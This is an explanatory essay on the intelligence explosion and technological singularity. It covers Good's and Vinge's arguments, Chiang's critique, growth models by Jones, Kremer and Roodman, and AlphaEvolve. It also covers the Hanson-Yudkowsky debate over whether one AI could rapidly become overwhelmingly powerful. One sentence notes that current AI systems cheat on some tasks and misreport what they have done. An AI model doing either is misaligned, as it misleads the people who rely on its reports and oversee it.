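# Intelligence explosion and the technological singularity: could digital minds outpace human-driven innovation?

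## What an intelligence explosion would be, and the case against expecting one

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that years of advances arrive within months or less. This loop, in which a system helps build its own better successor, is called recursive self-improvement. Writers often use "technological singularity" as a synonym. The phrase loosely means a point past which people can't foresee the changes machines bring about, but its strict meaning, from the mathematics of growth, is a quantity that reaches infinity in finite time.

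The idea dates from the early 1960s and for decades interested mainly science fiction writers, futurists and a few philosophers. Today the leading AI companies openly aim to automate their own research, and economists model what might follow. Much of the disagreement is about where new ideas come from. If they come from intelligent individuals, machines that can build more intelligent machines could leave human inventors behind. But new ideas may instead come from large populations whose members share tools and build on one another's work. In that case, an intelligent machine is only one more contributor, and its makers would have to reproduce much more than intelligence to cause an explosion.

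### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the intelligence explosion its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity, and drew the consequence in a couple of sentences. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
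2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses everyone.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than any person could.
4. Each machine in the series can do the same again, with gains that do not dwindle.
5. An intelligence explosion follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good stated the second and third steps outright, offered the first as a forecast and left the fourth implicit, though the argument depends most on the fourth. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument and calls the fourth step the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also describes how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence yielded only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine would be more intelligent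 than its maker, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it began. Chalmers replies that the thesis need only hold for one kind of machine, for a hundred generations or so.

Good supported the first premise with a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" they could probably build an ultraintelligent one. Nothing in the text supports the figure. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had similarly guessed that once engineers could match the latent intelligence of a baby, they could match the baby Newton's for a small percentage more money. He allowed in that essay that machine intelligence might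 have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and he guessed 1978 as the date. In the 1965 paper he moved the forecast to some time before the end of the century, and both dates have passed.

### Vinge's singularity, and three claims that travel together

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, brought the word "singularity" into wide use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the human brain. After that, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is a claim about the limits of forecasting and doesn't involve any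 infinite quantity.

John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in a conversation in the 1950s for a break in human history that ever-faster technology seemed to be approaching. Vinge thought this missed the point, because von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Vinge also distinguished the speed of a mind from its quality. He called a human-like mind that ran faster "weakly" superhuman. He considered a better kind of mind to be different, since even a thousand years of a dog's mind running at very high speed might not add up to one human insight. Other authors reserve the word for a strict sense, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) defines the singularity as infinite progress in finite time.

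People tend to use these names without distinguishing the claims that AI will surpass people, that AI progress will accelerate, and that innovation as a whole will accelerate, but one can be true without the others. In the dwindling series above, machines surpass their makers without any acceleration. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving systems, similarly warns that even measured gains in a system's skill at improving systems, over a few generations, do not imply that the gains will compound. AI progress might also speed up well before any machine outdoes the best researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts an arrangement as recursive self-improvement even if people still do almost all of the research.

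It is a further assumption that AI would speed up progress in every other field. Good made this assumption without comment. In his 1962 essay, "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". An associate editor of the volume was less sure, and added a note that even a very good artificial intelligence might take a very long time to solve some problems. Most current definitions are narrower. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities, define an intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an acceleration of AI progress only. They concentrate on the software-driven kind, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, with the stock of computer chips held fixed. They think such an explosion is possible, but concede that even generally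 superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### Chiang's reply

In March 2021 the science fiction author Ted Chiang published an essay in *The New Yorker* under the title "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". The idea of an intelligence explosion, Chiang holds there, becomes less plausible the more one scrutinises its implicit assumptions, a thesis that Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes in a notice for the University of Notre Dame. The historical and practical part of the case comes to five claims:

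1. Self-improving tools soon stop improving. Chiang's example is a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run.
2. Civilisation improves itself; the individual mind does not.
3. Innovation needs many people, partly because a larger population offers a larger pool of talent.
4. Those people must build on each other's work.
5. Replacing them would take billions of digital people.

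*Until Its Time Comes*, an independent reply to Chiang, agrees that self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation. It disputes Chiang's doubts about whether people can ever understand consciousness, and Chiang's picture of an AI system working alone. It argues that real systems draw constantly on what people write and do, and that researchers and machines look for improvements together. If that is right, the second and fourth claims describe the conditions under which AI develops but give no reason to expect it to stall.

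Chiang has two further arguments about Good's reasoning itself. The first compares it to an argument by the eleventh-century theologian Anselm of Canterbury. Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest being anyone can conceive, and that a God who exists is greater than one who does not, so God exists. Critics of this "ontological argument" object that nobody can define a thing into existence. Chiang draws the comparison because Good's paragraph also begins with a definition, of a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, and ends with a momentous event. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, a brief notice of the essay, highlights this comparison as its main point.

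Chiang misreads Good. The definition only fixes what "ultraintelligent" means. At the end of the paper, Good separately judges it "more probable than not" that such a machine will be built within the twentieth century. That was a forecast that events could refute, and they did, so it was not an argument from definition. Chiang's suspicion is still partly right. Because the definition covers all intellectual activities, Good could assume superiority in machine design without arguing for it, whereas a real system might outdo everyone at mathematics and remain a mediocre AI researcher. Good also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but only the unstated fourth premise supports that certainty.

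Chiang uses IQ to argue against that premise. He suggests that believers in an explosion imagine a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. If intelligence worked like that, easier cases should already be common. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130, and some have 160, but none of them knows how to raise another person's from 70 to 100, or how to make an animal much brighter. So there is little reason to think that greater intelligence brings the ability to create more intelligence.

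Chalmers had provided the basis for an answer eleven years earlier, when he distinguished methods of creating intelligence that people can easily improve from methods that they cannot. Biological reproduction belongs to the second group, since people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Machine learning belongs to the first, because an engineer can change the learning algorithm, extend the training and run the whole process again, which no teacher can do with a pupil's brain. AI developers have repeatedly built better systems while their own intelligence stayed the same, so the kind of improvement that Chiang could not find among humans is routine with machines. This does not show that AI systems will be better than their makers at improving AI, or that successive improvements will stay as large, but the failure to raise human IQs is poor evidence on either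 point.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, another independent reply, makes a different argument. A teacher with an IQ of 300 may be unable to produce a student with an IQ of 350, but a student with 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would cover the distance. This works only if the steps don't shrink, which is the point in dispute. The reply also observes that AI has a working "intelligence knob" in compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, test research ideas and run the finished systems. That is true, but someone has to buy the chips and electricity for each increase in compute, so it is a weaker case of a machine making itself smarter than it first appears.

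Another objection is that no single number measures intelligence. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require one. It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the ones people care about, such as the ability to do science. Both can be tested. The dispute is then about rates of growth, and the most developed academic criticism focuses on those rates. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the idea rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions and that Chalmers's defence does not justify them.

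### How ideas accumulate and growth speeds up

Ideas differ from most goods in that any number of people can use one at the same time, a property economists call non-rivalry. Ten workshops that share one lathe have to take turns, but a method that saves an hour a week saves that hour in every workshop that learns it, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Non-rivalry supports both sides of the argument. It explains why a large, connected population gets so much out of each inventor, and it also means that one improvement to an AI system's code can reach every running copy.

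Growth is exponential when each doubling takes as long as the one before. An intelligence explosion would need doubling times that shrink, and how they shrink matters a great deal. Take a technology whose first doubling lasts 12 months:

| Pattern of doubling times | Months to 5 doublings (32-fold) | Months to 10 doublings (1,024-fold) | Months to 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 60 | 120 | 1,200 |
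| Each 70% as long as the last | 33.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| A half, a third, a quarter of the first, and so on | 27.4 | 35.1 | 62.2 |

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, which is a singularity in the strict sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which Chalmers quotes, halves the time at each step (two years, one year, six months, three months), so the steps add up to four years.

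In the bottom row, doublings also come faster and faster, and growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but the doubling times add up without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Ord points out that the usual economic models leave out this kind of growth because the equation they start from allows nothing between an exponential and a strict singularity. His example is a technology that grows in proportion to its level multiplied by the logarithm of its level, which gives doubling times much like those in the bottom row. Ord adds that a strict singularity requires the time from one generation of AI to the next to fall towards zero. If a generation always takes at least a month, for example, the curve cannot reach infinity on any date, however large the gain each month.

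Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit must take effect before the date on which the curve goes vertical, and from then on the model no longer describes the world. The model could still describe the earlier period well, and if the limit is several orders of magnitude up, that period could include most of what matters.

Whether doubling times shrink depends on what goes into making ideas. Growth theorists describe this with an idea production function, an equation for the rate of new ideas. The form that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, as Ord gives it, is:

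rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas found so far. L is total research effort, and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers who work side by side repeating or crowding each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a team needs four times as many people to find ideas twice as fast. The exponent β, which is greater than zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

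If β is 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a team of fixed size adds the same amount every year. A technology that rose from 100 to 110 then rises to 120 and 130, so its growth rate falls from 10% to 5% by the time it reaches 200. To hold the rate at 10%, the team has to double each time the technology doubles, or quadruple if λ is 0.5. On Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the human population did. Chiang's third claim, that innovation needs many people, is in effect a claim about L.

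With AI, L can include digital workers. A digital worker is one running copy of an AI system that does work a skilled person would otherwise do, and more efficient software lets a given stock of chips run more copies. If A stands for that efficiency, raising A also raises L. The extra digital workers can do research that improves the software further, and progress accelerates by itself if the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The model doesn't use an IQ scale. Ord remarks that a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion" more than an explosion of intelligence, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making each copy smarter.

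The equation has one input, but real research has several, which may be complements or substitutes. Inputs are complements when a shortage of one limits the whole, and substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for running experiments. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half days. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes five days, so its speed at most doubles. But if extra thought could reduce the need for experiments, through better prediction of their results or smaller trials, the experiments would take less than five days. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how strongly the outcome depends on whether thinking and compute are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, the loop dies out for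 lack of compute, however many digital researchers there are. Sceptics expect this outcome, arguing that someone must eventually test ideas in large, costly experiments.

As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Chan and colleagues note that in 2023, AI systems could manage only tasks of a few seconds. In some settings, they now beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work. They also still cheat on some tasks, misreport what they have done, and fail at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

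## Tools that help build better tools

Chiang's first claim, that self-improving tools soon stop improving, concerns a process much older than computers. A cognitive tool is an invention that helps people think, and some cognitive tools make the next one easier to produce. Positional numerals are an example. To multiply 47 by 36, a pupil needs four products of single digits and a rule for lining them up and adding them, and the same rule works for numbers of any length. Roman numerals record quantities but have no such routine, so people who wrote with them usually calculated on a counting board. Once written calculation took less effort, people could attempt much larger projects. John Napier spent about twenty years on the tables of logarithms he published in 1614, which let astronomers and navigators replace multiplication with addition.

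The time a tool saves depends on how much of the work it speeds up, as with AI that speeds up only the coding in a research project. If better numerals make calculation four times as fast, a 100-day project to produce a table of logarithms that is 80% calculation takes 40 days, but a 100-day bridge design that is only 10% calculation takes 92.5 days.

Calculus was useful for more problems than most such tools. Before Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed it in the seventeenth century, mathematicians often needed a new trick to find the area under each new kind of curve. Afterwards, a few general rules covered an enormous range of cases. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky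 uses calculus as a model of what he calls insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. But nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. One insight often leads to another, but each has to be a different idea. Hanson adds that a few insights help almost everywhere, while a great many help with only one small thing.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

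The American engineer Douglas Engelbart tried to turn this haphazard process into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), written at the Stanford Research Institute, he set out to examine how people reach their present level of effectiveness, expecting to find where modern technology could raise it. A shorter version of the report, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Both quicker and better understanding would count as increased capability.

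Engelbart thought that computers could not do this alone, and that people's skills, knowledge and procedures had to develop along with them. In a later account on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website, he describes the computer as merely a supporting tool, and calls the mouse, windows and shared-screen conferencing "secondary derivatives" of his framework. In his strategy, which he called "bootstrapping", a team builds tools that improve its own work. Because that work is building tools, the next tools should come sooner and be better. Engelbart later wanted whole networks of organisations to work this way. The Institute distinguishes a group's ability to solve hard problems together from its ability to improve that ability, which it calls "getting smarter at getting smarter".

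Engelbart's team was productive by any ordinary standard. In 1968 it showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet, as Hanson recounts, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its inventions spread worldwide over the following decades, but they don't seem to have made the team itself radically more productive, even at improving its own tools.

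Yudkowsky attributed the failure to how little of the work the tools improved. He agreed with Engelbart that cutting and pasting on a screen beats retyping a page. But if Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%. The rest of the labour is thinking up good sentences and arguments, which a mouse doesn't help with. Hanson found this too dismissive. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers make an office worker only 10% more productive than 1950s equipment did, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only gains that go into still better tools count towards a self-sustaining loop.

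### The compiler that compiles itself

Chiang's compiler is a tool that works directly on itself. An optimising compiler translates programmers' source code into machine code and rearranges the machine code so that it runs faster. Suppose a programmer has written a new optimising compiler and has only an older, simpler one to translate it with.

1. The old compiler translates the new compiler's source code. The result, the slow build, contains all the new optimising rules, but its own machine code is slow, because the old compiler had no such rules to apply.
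2. The programmer runs the slow build on the same source code. Now the optimising rules work on the compiler itself, and the result is a fast build, which does the same job in less time.
3. The programmer runs the fast build on the source code once more. The same rules, working on the same text, give the same machine code, so the output is an exact copy of the fast build.

If the slow build took 60 seconds to compile some large program, the fast build might take 40, and every later build would also take 40. The second pass gains speed because it is the first to apply the new rules to the compiler itself, and a third pass only applies the same rules again. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a test. They can build it three times and treat any difference between the last two builds as the sign of a bug. The fast build is no better than the slow one at finding optimisations,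 so someone has to think of a new rule and write it into the source code to gain more speed.

Yudkowsky had used the same example in 2008 and noted an exception for a compiler that searches for possible improvements until its time runs out. A faster build would get through more of the search and find improvements that its predecessor missed. If the first round makes the compiler 20% faster and each later round adds a fifth of the previous gain, the total gain rises from 20% to 24% and then 24.8%, but never passes 25%.

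Yudkowsky borrows the quantity k from nuclear physics to describe when such a series keeps going. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. The searching compiler has a k of 0.2, and Chalmers's dwindling series of gains has a k of 0.5. When k is below 1, the total gain is the first gain divided by (1 − k), so a first gain of 20% leads to a total of 25% if k is 0.2 and 200% if k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

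Yudkowsky concedes that the analogy with uranium is inexact. Fissions are all alike, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. For a self-improving system, k, the average number of further improvements that each one leads to, therefore covers dissimilar ideas and may fall as the easy ones run out. Chiang's compiler fails for a simpler reason, which is that it produces no new ideas.

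In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO solved problems using rules of thumb that it could alter, including its rules for inventing rules. For example, it started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO became champion at a war game called Traveller without ever having played a human before, and Lenat also used it to design circuits. Then it ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat had been stepping in to prune its rules. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked insight, since it made its changes either blindly or by simple recipes. Lenat concluded that it lacked knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a vast database of common-sense facts. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. Either way, full access to its own rules helped EURISKO little once it stopped finding good new ones.

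### AlphaEvolve and Google's own machinery

Large language models can now provide a steady supply of candidate solutions. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, puts those candidates through a strict test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator that the user typically provides scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The language model can introduce ideas that were not in the starting program, and the evaluator filters out the ones that don't work.

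Google has used AlphaEvolve on the equipment that produces its AI. Google DeepMind (2025) reported three results:

- **Kernels.** AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important kernel (a small program for one core operation) 23% faster in Gemini, the company's language model.
- **Training.** The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- **Chips.** AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). After checks that the circuit still worked correctly, the change went into the design of an upcoming TPU.

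AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and sped up Gemini's training, so this is a real but small case of AI improving its own production. The figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. Suppose, generously, that a 1% saving makes the next AlphaEvolve 1% better at finding savings. If it would otherwise have saved another 1%, it now saves 1.01%. Nearly all of its further savings would come from working on new targets rather than from its earlier improvement to Gemini.

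A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) published results on new targets, including more work on chips. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". AlphaEvolve also improved the housekeeping of Spanner, a large Google database, which cut the data written to storage for each request by 20%. Ideas from that work reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than the 1% gain at Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already spent years removing waste from their own system. If so, the gains are smaller at the frontier, where an intelligence explosion would need them, than at firms that are catching up.

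Unlike Chiang's compiler, AlphaEvolve can turn up a new idea in another round, but people still decide what to look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes how the user writes a statement of the problem and supplies a starting program, usually a naive one. Experts then spent many months finding out which constraints they had left unstated and what to reward so that the search would lead to valid solutions. The faster kernel was a convenient target because speed is easy to measure. A better way to train a model is much harder to score, and someone first has to think of it as a target.

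### UberTool

If a loop like this sustained itself inside one company, that company might outpace everyone else. In November 2008, Hanson described the possibility as a business plan. An imaginary firm called UberTool plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improving a chosen set of tools, using each to improve the others. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main advances for its own toolmakers and reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

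Hanson accepts that tools which improve one another contribute to growth, but he says bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the world's growth rate. He later names these as the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Engelbart came closer to the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knows of. He understood early on that computer tools would improve one another, and in some detail what they would look like. Hanson doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

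A firm that keeps to itself loses most of that supply, but one that trades has trouble keeping its lead. Hanson lists several conditions that keep any one competitor from getting far ahead. When firms buy inputs from one another, a winner's suppliers gain too. When information leaks, rivals copy the best design, and common standards make the leaked information easier to use. He thinks this is the main reason the gains from farming and industry were less one-sided than those from the origin of life, when a single form seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals.

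Yudkowsky agrees that UberTool would fail, for a reason close to Hanson's. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. The rest still arrives from outside at the same pace, and the firm's rivals receive it too. He disagrees with Hanson when the tool is itself a mind. Engelbart's mouse did not change its users' brains, but Yudkowsky writes that the outcome might have been very different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. An AI that redesigns itself changes the mind that does the inventing. It can also take over work that the firm used to get from outside, so the firm's share of the progress it uses can grow beyond 1%.

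Yudkowsky's precedent is the step from apes to humans. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human one, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago and, by Yudkowsky's figure, share 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build cities. A fairly small change in brain design seems to have had very large effects. In the debate's 2013 sequel, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky adds that the growth of hominid brains is evidence of increasing returns. Each enlargement apparently benefited its owner more than the last, presumably because the wiring had improved.

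This shows that a better brain can be a great advantage, but it is weaker evidence about whether one AI developer could leave the others behind. The fossil record concerns survival and reproduction, and many researchers credit human success more to learning from one another than to individual brainpower. Hanson also points out that chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, because useful genes rarely cross between species. Among humans, innovations have spread by imitation and communication as well as by displacement. He asks what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to other AIs in the same way.

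Yudkowsky answers that minds with different designs store what they learn in incompatible forms. Two AI systems might each learn what an apple is and still be unable to exchange the concept, so most developers would find it easier to have their system learn everything from scratch. Hanson replies that this is true of researchers who want to publish something original, but that commercial software developers try hard to match standards and share components. He expects developers who start from scratch to lose to groups that pool small improvements. He also asks how many deep insights runaway improvement would take. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, which he considers nowhere near enough for a small project to take over the world. He saw no sign in AI research of so many discoveries so close together.

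Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that growth could be very fast. Hanson thought a change to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times as fast was likely enough within a century to be worth watching for. He expected it to come from digital copies of human brains, with the gains spread over many owners. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, the two men differed mainly on the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. Yudkowsky remarked that it is much easier to argue that AI systems would together outpace humans than that one of them would outpace the others.

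### How far ahead the leaders are

So far, Hanson has been closer to the truth about competition. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are large, conspicuous companies, unlike the unnoticed basement project that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and only some months behind.

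Google has also not treated AlphaEvolve as UberTool would have. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced that Google would offer it to selected outside customers that December, and Google put it on general sale in July 2026. By then it had imitators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* names three open-source systems that followed it: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), appeared five months after Google announced AlphaEvolve and matched or beat its reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It also did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget. These systems copied AlphaEvolve's public search procedure but not Google's best models or its chips, so matching AlphaEvolve on benchmarks is easier than matching what Google can do with it.

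As Yudkowsky expected, nobody can simply move a skill from one model's parameters into a model with a different design. This barrier has mattered less than he thought, because language models produce ordinary text and code, and developers can train one model on another's output. Hanson was also wrong to call it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, since developers have made a lot of progress toward it by doing roughly that. But he had also said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humans have accumulated, and the text that developers feed into their models is such an inheritance.

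Today's small gaps might not last if progress sped up. A lead in months becomes a larger lead in ability when ability doubles faster, unless rivals also learn to copy faster:

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage if rivals are 3 months behind | Leader's advantage if rivals are 1 week behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.01 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 1.2 times |
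| 1 week | about 8,000 times | 2 times |

Yudkowsky gives an extreme example in which a one-day lead becomes enormous. One team has working digital copies of human researchers a day before its rivals. If advanced hardware runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed, they do about a year of work in an hour. If they use that work to reach 100,000 times human speed, they do more than ten years of work in the next hour.

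Rivals might also copy faster, since their AI systems could help work out what the leader had done. But rivals now learn much of this from published research and products on sale, and a leader could withhold both. The leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell, so comparisons of public models may understate their lead over open-weight developers. They also make more of their own tools than Engelbart could. Google designs chips, writes kernels and trains models, and has used AlphaEvolve for all three, though it still depends on other firms to manufacture the chips.

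## Population size and the pace of invention

Chiang's third claim is that innovation needs many people. Economists have argued much the same for decades. The claim can support the case for an intelligence explosion as easily as the case against one, because software might one day do the work of many people.

The economists' argument starts from the non-rivalry of ideas, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. If one person in a million has a useful new idea each year, a world of 10 million people gets ten ideas a year, and a world of 10 billion gets 10,000. But a growing population also has more people to feed from a limited amount of land.

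### Kremer's loop

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put both effects into one model. It takes only a few lines.

1. People produce food and other goods from a fixed amount of land. If p is population and A is the level of technology, output is A × p^α. The exponent α is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A ÷ p^(1−α).
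2. As Thomas Malthus argued, population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Income per person therefore stays near subsistence, and better technology leads to more people. The growth rate of p is the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). If α is two thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. The growth rate of A is therefore g × p, where g is inventiveness per person.
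4. Combining the last two lines, the growth rate of p is g × p ÷ (1 − α).

More people have more ideas, which produce more food, which supports more people, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. This simple version sets λ to 1 and β to 0 in the idea production function, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find.

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) provides independent support for the second line. It compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land had made populations denser but not noticeably richer.

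Kremer tested the whole model in two ways. The first test used estimates of world population over the past million years, divided into 37 periods. For every extra billion people at the start of a period, population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the model requires. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the line would have been flat. Average growth also rose, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.073% a year from then until 1600. The main interruptions to this acceleration were disasters such as the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the fall of China's Ming dynasty.

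The fit is looser than these results suggest, because the rapid growth of the past two centuries largely determines the slope. If population had followed the same line from the year 1, when about 170 million people were alive, it would have reached infinity in the twelfth century.

The second test compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC, as the ice melted at the end of the last ice age. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

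| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | none | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, while Tasmania had neither tool and had lost others that its people once made. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120 if land area had nothing to do with technology.

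That is striking, but it is a single ordering of five places, and land area could matter for other reasons, such as larger landmasses having more species that people might domesticate. The model fits the actual densities less well than the ranking. Matching the Old World's density requires a link between population and growth more than six times as strong as in the first test, and even then the model gives the Americas only about a sixth of their actual density.

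### If nothing had broken the loop

When a quantity's growth rate is proportional to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares the doubling times implied by Kremer's fitted line with the actual ones.

| World population | Years to double on the fitted line | Years it took |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 | about 110 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 | about 43 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 | about 48 |
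| 8 to 16 billion | 12 | – |

If the population had followed the fitted line from one billion people, around 1820, all its later doublings would have taken a total of 191 years. The population would have become infinite in about 2010, which is a singularity in the strict sense. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had done a similar calculation in 1960 and, presumably as a joke, put the date at Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

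Economic output followed the pattern for longer than population did. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In inflation-adjusted dollars, it rose from $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400) to about $74 trillion. Roodman fitted a model in which growth can depend on the size of the economy and random shocks have lasting effects, so a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy in the next. He simulated thousands of possible futures. The model's median date for output reaching infinity is 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that estimate extends 16 years either way.

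In a later reply to a critic, Roodman writes that feedback makes the growth rate rise with output to the power of about 0.55, less steeply than in Kremer's simple model, where the power is 1. Each doubling of output then takes about 68% as long as the last. This is still enough for a singularity, as any power above zero would be.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that some neglected factor must eventually matter, such as the time it takes people to adopt an innovation. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. The model also fits the past two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above what it predicted from earlier history, and since 1990 output has been well below. The smooth curve through his data reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth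 of about 11% a year from 2019. Actual growth since 2019 has been roughly 3% a year.

### Why the loop broke, and what could close it

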